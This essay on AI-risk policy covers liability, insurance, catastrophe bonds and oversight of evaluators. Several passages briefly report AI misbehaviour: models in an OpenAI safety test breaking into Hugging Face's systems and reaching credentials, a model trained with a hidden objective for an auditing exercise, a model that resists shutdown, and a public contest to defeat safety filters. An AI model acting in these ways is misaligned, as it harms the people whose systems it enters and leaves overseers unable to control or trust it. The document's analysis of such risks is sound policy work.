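Someone paid in shares can have a financial reason to keep quiet about a small risk of disaster, even though a disaster would wipe out her shares. Suppose a warning would reduce the company's value by 10%, while a disaster would destroy it. If she holds shares worth *S* and puts the chance of a disaster at *p*, warning costs her 0.1*S* and silence costs her *pS* on average. She gains financially from speaking up only if *p* is above 10%. Giving her more shares doesn't change this threshold, because both losses grow in proportion. The public would want to hear about a 1% chance of a catastrophe, but at that level she expects to lose more by warning than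 by staying silent.

One objection is that shares make her warning more convincing. If she stands to lose a fortune by speaking, her colleagues know she means it. They may also listen more if she is paid as they are, because they will see her as one of them rather than an outsider sent to slow them down. Whether people inside the company listen to warnings may matter as much as whether anybody gives them. But a company that believes its assessors only when they sacrifice their savings has a poor process for judging risk, and some assessors will stay silent to protect their money.

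Cost is a weaker objection, because although replacing everyone's shares with cash would be expensive, only a small part of the staff assesses risk. Deciding who belongs to that group is harder. Engineers who build a model often know most about its faults, and moving between safety work and other jobs would be awkward if people's pay changed every time. A company could instead pay a large prize to anyone whose warning turned out to be right, but people without savings could not afford to work on those terms, and a warning that prevents a disaster is hard to prove right.

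On balance, cash seems better than shares for people whose main job is to assess risk. Anthropic already accepts that outside evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. But an assessor paid in cash still depends on the company for her salary and promotion, and she usually advises someone else who makes the decision. If the executives who make it hold large numbers of shares, the most important conflict of interest remains.

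### What AI staff have already cashed in

Shares in a private company are somewhat like deferred pay, because staff cannot easily sell them. AI companies have been making them easier to sell. Wilson reported in *AI liquidity* (June 2026) that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. In August, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at an $852 billion valuation, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI had arranged a $6.6 billion sale the previous October and a $1.5 billion sale in 2024.

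Employees have ordinary reasons to sell their shares, which can leave them with tax bills and little cash, and many of OpenAI's staff had earned theirs some time before. But once an employee has sold, a later disaster cannot reduce what she received unless her contract lets the company take it back. In that respect she is like the Lehman executives who sold in 2005, even if she has no doubts about the company's safety.

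Investors reportedly offered to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from Anthropic's staff earlier in 2026, but employees sold less than that. 金融界 suggests that some held on because they expected a better price after the company went public. They still have a lot to lose from a disaster, as did Lehman's chief executive, who kept millions of shares. But if they were waiting for a better price, their decision reflects confidence in the share price more than concern about risk.

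A public listing will make it easier for them to sell their shares. Who holds the shares also matters because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The people with the most to gain from a release could therefore overrule one of the bodies meant to look further ahead.

### Losses too large or too late to claw back

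The ten executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman took out about $2.5 billion between them. Recovering every dollar would have covered less than 1.4% of the $182 billion AIG rescue. Clawbacks are meant more to deter people than to compensate victims, but deterrence is also limited by how much a person has to lose. Someone who would lose everything she owns in a $1 billion disaster has no further financial reason to prevent a larger one.

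Time is as much of a problem as wealth. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a manager who serves for twenty years has a 98% chance of leaving before one happens. If the company could reclaim her pay for ten years after she left, she would still have a 97% chance of keeping it.

She and her family could be among the victims of the worst disasters. That ought to frighten her more than any clawback, but it will only if she believes such a disaster could happen.

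## Can liability, compulsory insurance or catastrophe bonds return the loss to those who took the risk?

Clawbacks and personal liability target people who own too little to cover the loss, or who left long before the disaster. A company lasts longer and owns more, so most proposals for returning the loss target it instead. In the United States, the victim of an AI accident would ordinarily have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. That is hard when even the developer cannot fully explain why its model acted as it did.

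Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of a person who blasts dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger. Both must pay for the harm they cause, even if they took precautions, because the activity is unusual and dangerous even when done carefully. Weil would treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

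Under a negligence rule, courts in practice judge reasonable care largely by what the rest of an industry does, so a developer that matches its competitors may escape liability even when the whole industry is careless. Trout points out that an insurer covering every developer would then have a reason to keep the common standard low. Under strict liability, a developer saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including one that no competitor has tried.

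According to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, the usual case for strict liability overlooks how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. This objection is serious for everyday injuries, because victims' own health and property policies often compensate them at lower cost than a lawsuit. It is weaker for disasters, where preventing the loss matters far more than the cost of handling claims. Critics also fear that strict liability would discourage useful research. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) answers that a government can subsidise such research directly, which is better targeted than sparing every developer the cost of its accidents.

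### Damages for accidents that could have been worse

No liability rule can collect more than a company owns. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes that courts charge companies for this risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

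Suppose a company's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $900 billion of harm that nobody could collect. The expected harm is 0.001 × $900 billion = $0.9 billion a year. If the same weakness also causes three smaller accidents a year on average, a court could add $0.3 billion to the damages for each. In general, where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *U* the uncollectable harm and *n* the expected number of smaller accidents a year, the addition is

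*pU*/*n*.

The company would then pay, on average, as much as if it could cover the whole catastrophe. It would also pay in ordinary years, so it could no longer build up a clean record while the risk stayed high.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the harm they suffered.

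American courts would resist such an award. They normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have been reluctant to approve high multiples of the victim's loss. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would vary wildly and that a company might get a more reliable return from spending on good lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that a legislature could change the rules, and that regulators have to estimate the same risk before they have seen how the system fails. He also told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that juries can be inaccurate as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the damages they expect to pay. That is right about the total amount of care, but a company facing erratic awards would have little idea which fault to fix.

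The proposal depends on smaller accidents being frequent enough. If one happened only once every hundred years, *n* would be 0.01 and the court would have to add $90 billion to the damages. The company would have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without paying anything. The punitive damages would then be a tail risk too, and managers could ignore them for the same reasons they ignore the catastrophe.

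Companies might also prevent the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If courts kept charging $0.3 billion per accident, a developer that cut its accidents from three a year to one would save $0.6 billion a year, even if the 0.1% risk stayed the same. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore charge most for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court could do this only if experts understood how preventing those accidents affects the risk of catastrophe, and for AI they often don't.

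### A narrow, deep insurance mandate

Developers pay punitive damages after something has gone wrong, but they pay insurance premiums beforehand. Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their models' abilities are. A developer that no insurer would cover could release its model only if it had enough capital from investors to insure itself.

Trout also wants compulsory insurance but would not let developers insure themselves. Many large companies, including Google and Microsoft, own a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for claims, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Either arrangement can provide money for victims, but the people judging the risk would still answer to the developer, and their optimism is one of the things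 the insurance should correct.

Much depends on the other terms. Trout contrasts two designs:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many harms, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
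| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |
| Likely result, in Trout's view | Insurers compete for customers and wait for claims data, while the largest developers insure themselves | One specialist insurer studies the risk in advance |

Nobody sells the cover that the deep mandate would require. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry run a joint pool if the developers refused. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year, which a company with quarterly revenue of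 $17 billion can afford.

Trout prefers a mutual because its members own it and share any surplus, so they all gain when one of them prevents an accident. Developers could also lend engineers to the mutual, which would ease insurers' shortage of expertise. The pool would charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent losses.

An insurer with only $2 billion at stake may still have too little reason to prevent a much larger disaster. A $1 billion precaution that halves a 1% chance of $1,000 billion of harm would cut society's expected loss by $5 billion, but it would cut this insurer's by just 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million, so the insurer would not offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Trout responds that safety efforts hardly change once the possible damage is large enough, because much the same measures would prevent a large accident and an enormous one. This may well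 be true of protecting a model from theft, but it is less convincing for measures that matter only in the worst cases, such as preparing for a model that resists being shut down.

### The American nuclear regime

Trout's plan borrows from nuclear power. Utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors in the 1950s because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, put the liability on a reactor's operator, and capped what the operator owes. A pool of insurers provides the first layer of cover, now $500 million for each site.

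If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle any losses above that.

The nuclear industry has a mutual too, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators inspect one another. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. But AI developers may be less willing to show rivals' engineers how their systems work, because they compete for customers, whereas most of these utilities had regional monopolies.

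Trout would make AI developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, so victims would claim only from the developer. This would reduce litigation and let insurers commit all their capacity to covering the developer. But a business that used a model recklessly would pay nothing. Trout accepts this because developers can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply than their customers can, and he expects customers to have less control as models become more autonomous.

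Trout and Weil disagree about capping developers' liability. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims. But he argues that AI developers should bear the whole risk, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability. A legal limit set well above what a company could pay, with compulsory insurance behind it, would leave the company with at least as much at stake as before. He suggests that limits much beyond $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful.

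That reply is weaker than it was in 2024, because Anthropic is now worth $965 billion and a $200 billion cap could spare its owners most of what they would otherwise risk. If they could lose only $200 billion, they would pay no more than $1 billion to halve a 1% risk. They might still lose customers and investors after a disaster, but the cap would make the law a weaker deterrent.

### Making rivals pay

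Friedman would go further than the nuclear regime. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, all the other developers would have to cover the rest. He modelled the plan on the state funds through which American insurers must pay the claims of a failed competitor.

In an example with five developers, each can pay $100 billion, and one has a 1% chance each year of causing $400 billion of harm. If the harm occurred, that company would pay its $100 billion and the other four would pay $75 billion each. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would save the company only 0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion, just as it would today. But it would also save each rival $0.375 billion, or $1.5 billion between them. The five companies' total saving would be $2 billion, which is the precaution's full value to society.

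The plan leaves the dangerous company's own incentives unchanged and relies on its rivals to put pressure on it. No rival would pay for the precaution alone, since it costs $1 billion and is worth only $0.375 billion to each of them, so they would need an agreement. Friedman suggests they could agree on audits and safety practices, share tools for controlling AI, and set up a mutual insurer. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

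Friedman also answers the worry that companies would take more risk with their rivals' money. The responsible company would have to exhaust its own money before anyone else paid. He adds that a judgment-proof company already takes risks at the expense of victims and taxpayers. He would rather put that expense on other developers, who are in a better position to object.

Each company's share would depend on a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, which measure a developer's size better than its care. A disaster costing $400 billion would also probably reduce the value of every AI company, just when each surviving company had to find $75 billion. Unlike nuclear operators, AI companies would not know in advance the most they could owe.

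### The lesson of cyber insurance

All these plans give insurers, or companies acting like insurers, a reason to check on developers, but there is good evidence that a reason may not be enough. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to customers who adopted them, much as people fit sprinklers to get fire insurance.

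In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the cyber insurance market grew but companies did not become much more secure. Victims kept many attacks quiet, so insurers had little data, and attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved. Testing a large company's network properly takes a lot of expertise, so insurers mostly relied on questionnaires. A customer could truthfully report that it used a second login step even if it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security did not lower their customers' premiums.

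Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way as cyber insurance, since AI changes faster and is even harder to inspect. They would rather have regulators act in advance by requiring audits, tests and reports of harm. Federal lawmakers waited until 2022 to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, ten years after the meeting on cyber insurance. Allen likewise finds that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never built a reliable way to verify what customers told insurers.

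Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve this problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously and largely agree on certain controls to require of every customer. Testing an AI model by attacking it is also cheap, unlike testing a nuclear plant that way. He argues that even a premium based only on size has some use, because it rises when a developer deploys its models more widely, and competition pushes developers to do that too fast.

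Trout concedes that insurers sometimes make learning harder. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because written findings might help someone sue. He proposes to address this with disclosure laws and with strict liability, under which evidence of negligence matters less.

Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than their titles suggest. They are mainly describing competing insurers who cover many customers for common losses, and Trout agrees that such a market would do little to prevent catastrophes. His case for a single specialist insurer relies heavily on the example of nuclear power, where the technology changed slowly and inspectors could return to the same reactor for decades, while an AI insurer might have a few months to inspect each model.

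### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors could take on some of the risk instead. A catastrophe bond pays its buyers extra interest, but they lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too. A separate legal entity would hold the buyers' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the buyers a yearly coupon. If the disaster happened, the money would go towards the damages.

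Buyers of catastrophe bonds would hold a short-volatility position, like the fund that sold puts on the share index. But they post the whole amount in advance, so they cannot default as AIG nearly did. If they charged too little for the risk, they would bear the loss and the victims would still be paid.

Requiring investors in catastrophe bonds to post the money upfront doesn't protect people who invest through someone else. A fund manager who filled a portfolio with these bonds would show high, steady returns until a disaster struck, and could collect bonuses on those returns before then. The fund's investors would need to know what it held.

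With no record of AI catastrophes, someone has to guess the price. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the money each year, and add four to six times that amount as compensation for uncertainty. Other catastrophe bonds have typically paid two to five times. The coupon is therefore

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons, they would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds or investors gained confidence.

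The contract must also define what counts as a disaster, and each kind of trigger has a drawback:

- A court award is accurate but may take years, during which victims wait and investors' money is tied up.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, allows quick payment. But the event might occur without a catastrophe, or a catastrophe without the event.
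- A threshold for losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but gives each company less reason to be careful.

Reti and Weil suggest that the money could go into escrow after a measurable event and stay there until a court confirmed who was liable. One reader of their article asked what would happen if a person willingly helped the AI, or if systems from several developers acted together. A contract can settle such questions in advance only if its drafters think of them.

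Outsiders might learn something about the danger from a bond's price, but it would be hard to interpret. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 1% plus 11 percentage points for uncertainty, 2% plus 10 points, or 4% plus 8 points. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers assume. But investors might also refuse because they disliked the trigger, or because the bond would probably fail just as their technology shares fell. The difference in price between two developers' bonds with identical terms would be more informative, because investors' general dislike of AI risk would affect both.

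Like any insurance, a bond that pays for the damage a developer causes gives the developer less reason to prevent it. To counter this, Reti and Weil would add a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety, drawing on work by evaluators such as METR. On a $500 million bond, a difference of four percentage points in the surcharge would cost $20 million a year. Whoever compiled the index would face much the same pressure as the rating agencies did, and would need similar protection from the companies it graded.

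### The government as last payer

A government would probably help after a large AI disaster, whatever the law said. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or a vital industry, so developers already have a kind of free insurance. Charging them for it would reduce moral hazard, but only if careful developers paid less. The fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover depended on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully. The American fund for oil spills draws mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, which has the same defect.

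Trout would make developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Some of those experts would work for the developers, so he needs a way to get honest answers. He proposes the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule for surveys. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Part of the score for an answer is

ln(share who gave it ÷ share whom respondents predicted would give it).

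If 30% of experts put the yearly risk above 1% and respondents expected only 15% to do so, that answer would score ln 2, or about 0.69. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others realize, so honesty is the best strategy as long as most others are honest too. To stop developers from understating the risk to reduce their fees, the government could exclude each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

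Some of the money would go to safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive (5 × 1)² = $25 million, while a project with a single $5 million contribution would receive no matching money.

Honest experts can still all make the same mistake, as AIG and the rating agencies did about mortgages. Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing. Even a roughly estimated fee would be better than none, and the government had collected none before it rescued AIG.

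### Bills in Congress

American politicians have mostly been debating simpler changes. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Earlier that month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argued that this would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

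A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Market pressure protects third parties least because they are not the developer's customers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

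A separate Senate proposal could extend and restrict liability. Negotiators discussed a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development, but would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

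Most American injury law is state law, so a federal law that overrides state law could affect liability more than it appears to. Weil warns that judges sometimes read federal safety rules as replacing the right to sue, unless Congress includes a clause that preserves it.

Other governments have stepped back from liability. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm. The state's 2025 law instead requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, and limits penalties to $1 million per violation (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision (Tech Policy Press, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

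### Losses beyond compensation

Liability would not cover some harms even if everyone survived to sue. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a system that causes an accident. No court would make Meta pay for the accident, although publishing the model made it more likely.

Compensation fails altogether for the worst disasters, because it requires a surviving claimant, a working court or some other way to establish the claim, and somebody with enough money to pay it. A mutual or an industry-wide fund can raise the amount available, but a large enough disaster would ruin all its members at once. Trout notes that governments would also be unable to pay the damages from a disaster that threatened human existence.

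Catastrophe bond prices would reflect only the risk of disasters after which money still mattered. An investor who thought that AI might kill everyone would not demand a higher coupon for that risk, because human extinction would make all his other investments worthless too.

Punitive damages for smaller accidents and fees on training runs can go further, since the developer pays them before a catastrophe. But someone has to set the amounts. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives would be worth $80,000 trillion. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $80 billion, and few developers would go ahead. If the chance were one in ten million, the fee would be $8 billion, and the richest developers might go ahead. Insurers can correct their prices for fires and car accidents as claims come in, but nobody could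 use claims to learn which of these fees was right.

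## Can oversight reward the discovery of danger before a disaster?

AI disasters, unlike car accidents, are too rare to learn from as they happen, so rewards and penalties have to depend on something people can observe more often. Several times a year, a regulator could check whether an evaluator finds a fault that is known to be there, or whether a company reports a near miss.

Such rewards can also be much smaller than a bond. When disasters were very rare, careful testing cost an evaluator an extra $200,000 per model and was worthwhile only with a bond of more than $500 million. Paying for faults found could have the same effect for a few hundred thousand dollars, if somebody knows how many faults there were to find.

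### Planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, someone inserts known flaws into a system and counts how many the evaluator finds. Suppose a careful evaluator finds each flaw 90% of the time and a careless one finds it 50% of the time. With five flaws, the careful evaluator has a 59% chance of finding them all (0.9⁵) and the careless one has a 3% chance (0.5⁵). A perfect score would therefore move a client from even odds that an evaluator is careful to odds of about 19 to 1, as much as 73 clean clearances did.

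Each flaw found multiplies the odds that an evaluator is careful by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each flaw missed divides them by five. An evaluator that finds four out of five is therefore twice as likely to be careful as careless, while one that finds three is probably careless. A regulator that required a perfect score would bar 41% of careful evaluators. With 20 planted flaws and a pass mark of 15, about 99% of careful evaluators and 2% of careless ones would pass.

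The regulator can also use the test to set evaluators' pay. Out of five planted flaws, the careful evaluator finds 4.5 on average and the careless one 2.5. A bonus of $100,000 per flaw would earn the careful evaluator $200,000 more than the careless one, which covers the cost of its care. If only one model in ten contained planted flaws, and evaluators couldn't tell which, the bonus would have to be $1 million per flaw. The right bonus depends on how often the regulator runs the test, whereas the size of a bond depends on how often disasters happen.

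Airports have used tests like this for decades. In 2015 the American news media reported that undercover inspectors got fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nearly 14 years had passed without a repeat of the September 2001 hijackings, and passengers could not have told from that record how poor the screening was.

AI companies have begun to try it too. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed, so the exercise also gave some idea of how much restricted access hinders an evaluator.

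The main weakness is that planted flaws may not resemble the dangerous ones, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of. Suppose half of the real dangers resemble the planted flaws. An evaluator that finds 90% of the flaws of that kind but only 10% of the others will score 90% on the test while missing half of the real dangers.

Software engineers have a formula that shows how much this matters. If an evaluator finds *s* of *S* planted faults and also *n* real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

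*n* × *S*/*s*.

An evaluator that found 8 of 10 planted faults and 4 real ones would estimate that there were 5 real faults and that it had missed one. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If real faults were half as likely to be found, there would be about 10, and the evaluator would have missed six.

Evaluators may also learn to recognise the planted flaws, particularly if the same people plant them every year. A separate body could keep changing the flaws and copy faults from real incidents. It would have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous abilities, since nobody should teach a model to make a weapon in order to test an evaluator. Even with these precautions, planted flaws are better for identifying bad evaluators than for confirming good ones, because an evaluator that misses easy faults will probably miss hard ones, but one that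 finds the easy faults may still miss the hard ones.

### Choosing evaluators by lot

An evaluator gains little from a good score if developers prefer to hire someone more lenient. Auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when the regulator assigned them by lottery, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. A similar scheme could apply to AI.

In the earlier example of a false alarm, an evaluator that would lose business worth 1 by wrongly calling a model dangerous spoke up only if it was at least 83% sure. The public wanted to hear from it at about 5%. If developers no longer chose their evaluators, a false alarm might cost only 0.01 in extra work and embarrassment. The evaluator would then speak up when

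*q* × 0.02 × 10 > (1 − *q*) × 0.01,

which means when *q* is above about 5%, as the public wants. The cost shouldn't fall to zero, though, because an evaluator with nothing to lose would raise the alarm at the faintest suspicion.

In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment creating a scheme of this kind. A board would have assigned rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. The final law replaced the scheme with a study, and issuers still choose which agencies rate their products.

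AI has fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat has pollution auditors, and they specialize in different subjects, such as biology or hacking, so a lottery might have only two or three names for each subject. A lottery would also remove a good incentive along with the bad one, because an excellent evaluator would get no more work than a mediocre one. The regulator could restore the good incentive by giving more tickets to evaluators who do well on planted-flaw tests.

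### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes they prevented, since aircraft, training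 and air traffic control improved at the same time, but they show that people will describe their own mistakes if they have something to gain.

AI had a widely publicised near miss in July 2026. Axios reported that during a safety test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI (2026) published an account five days later and brought in METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to assess how its models had behaved.

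In this case another company noticed the intrusion and had its own reasons to make it public. If the models had escaped their test but stayed within OpenAI's network, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them.

Regulators have to be careful when they compare companies by the number of near misses they report. A company that has 40 near misses and reports 30 is safer and more honest than one that has 100 and reports two, but by that count it looks fifteen times worse. Regulators should therefore penalize concealment. If reporting an incident costs a company $5 million in embarrassment, and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $50 million to make reporting the less expensive choice.

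### Estimating the cost of imaginary disasters

Near misses show only the dangers that have already begun to appear. To examine dangers that haven't, the US Treasury asks insurers to imagine a terrorist attack. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains how this works in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks.

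Every year the Treasury writes a detailed scenario and asks each insurer to estimate its total loss, including how much it would pay itself and how much the government would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the total came to more than $240 billion.

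Insurers have had to take part since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of policy, and at least 90% respond. The whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, which would give insurers practice at estimating losses without historical data.

The exercise would be especially useful for silent AI cover. To calculate its losses from a failure at one model provider, an insurer would have to read its ordinary policies to find out which ones would pay. It might discover that it had been covering a tail risk without knowing it.

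But these estimates do not provide a price, because the Treasury asks how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. A $240 billion loss requires premiums of $240 million a year if it happens once in a thousand years, and $24 million if it happens once in ten thousand. For the same reason, Carpenter and colleagues are too hopeful when they argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI. An insurer can carefully estimate the damage from an event that will never happen. Another problem, which they acknowledge, is that an AI catastrophe could set off others around the world, while the terrorism scenarios describe one or two attacks in particular places.

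An insurer also gains nothing from doing well in the terrorism exercise, but bank regulators attach consequences to their stress tests. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested how 19 large American banks would cope with a deeper recession, and made ten of them raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. An AI regulator could ask each developer how long it would take to notice that someone had stolen a model, and require slow ones to improve their security before the next release.

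### Paying people who report faults

Employees often know about a danger before any evaluator does. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where federal law often entitles whistleblowers to a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

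AI companies can make speaking up very expensive for their staff. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

A share of a small penalty would not make up for what an engineer can lose by reporting a danger. If she risks $3 million in pay and shares, and the reward is 20% of the penalty, the penalty has to be at least $15 million to cover her loss. This sort of reward is also paid only when a law has been broken, so an engineer who thinks a legal model is too dangerous would get nothing. She needs protection from dismissal more than she needs a reward.

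Companies also pay outsiders to find faults. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat a new set of filters. More than 300 people tried over several days. Four got through every level and shared $55,000. Contests like this buy many attempts inexpensively, from people who have no reason to please the company.

However, the company has to outbid other buyers. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single unknown software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. A company should also exclude its own engineers from its rewards, because someone who can create a fault could arrange for a friend to find it.

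### What disclosure leaves out

Outsiders can miss the danger even when more information is published, though publication seems like a simpler remedy because it lets them look for themselves. For example, Lo's second hypothetical fund imitated a sold put by trading shares. An investor who could see every position would have found a $1.2 million holding in one company, which would alarm nobody.

But the put that the fund was imitating covered 10 million of those shares at a strike price of $25. If the share price ended at $15, the fund would lose ($25 − $15) × 10 million = $100 million, because it would have kept buying as the price fell. The danger came from the manager's rule for what to buy next, which did not appear in the list of positions. Lo concluded that an investor can see all of a fund's positions and still not see its risk.

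An AI company's test scores describe today's model, but the safety margin also depends on what the company will do as its models improve. To judge that margin, an outsider would first need to know which test result would make the company stop, and whether the company set that rule before running the test. The outsider would also need to know who can change the rule and how much money they would lose by obeying it.

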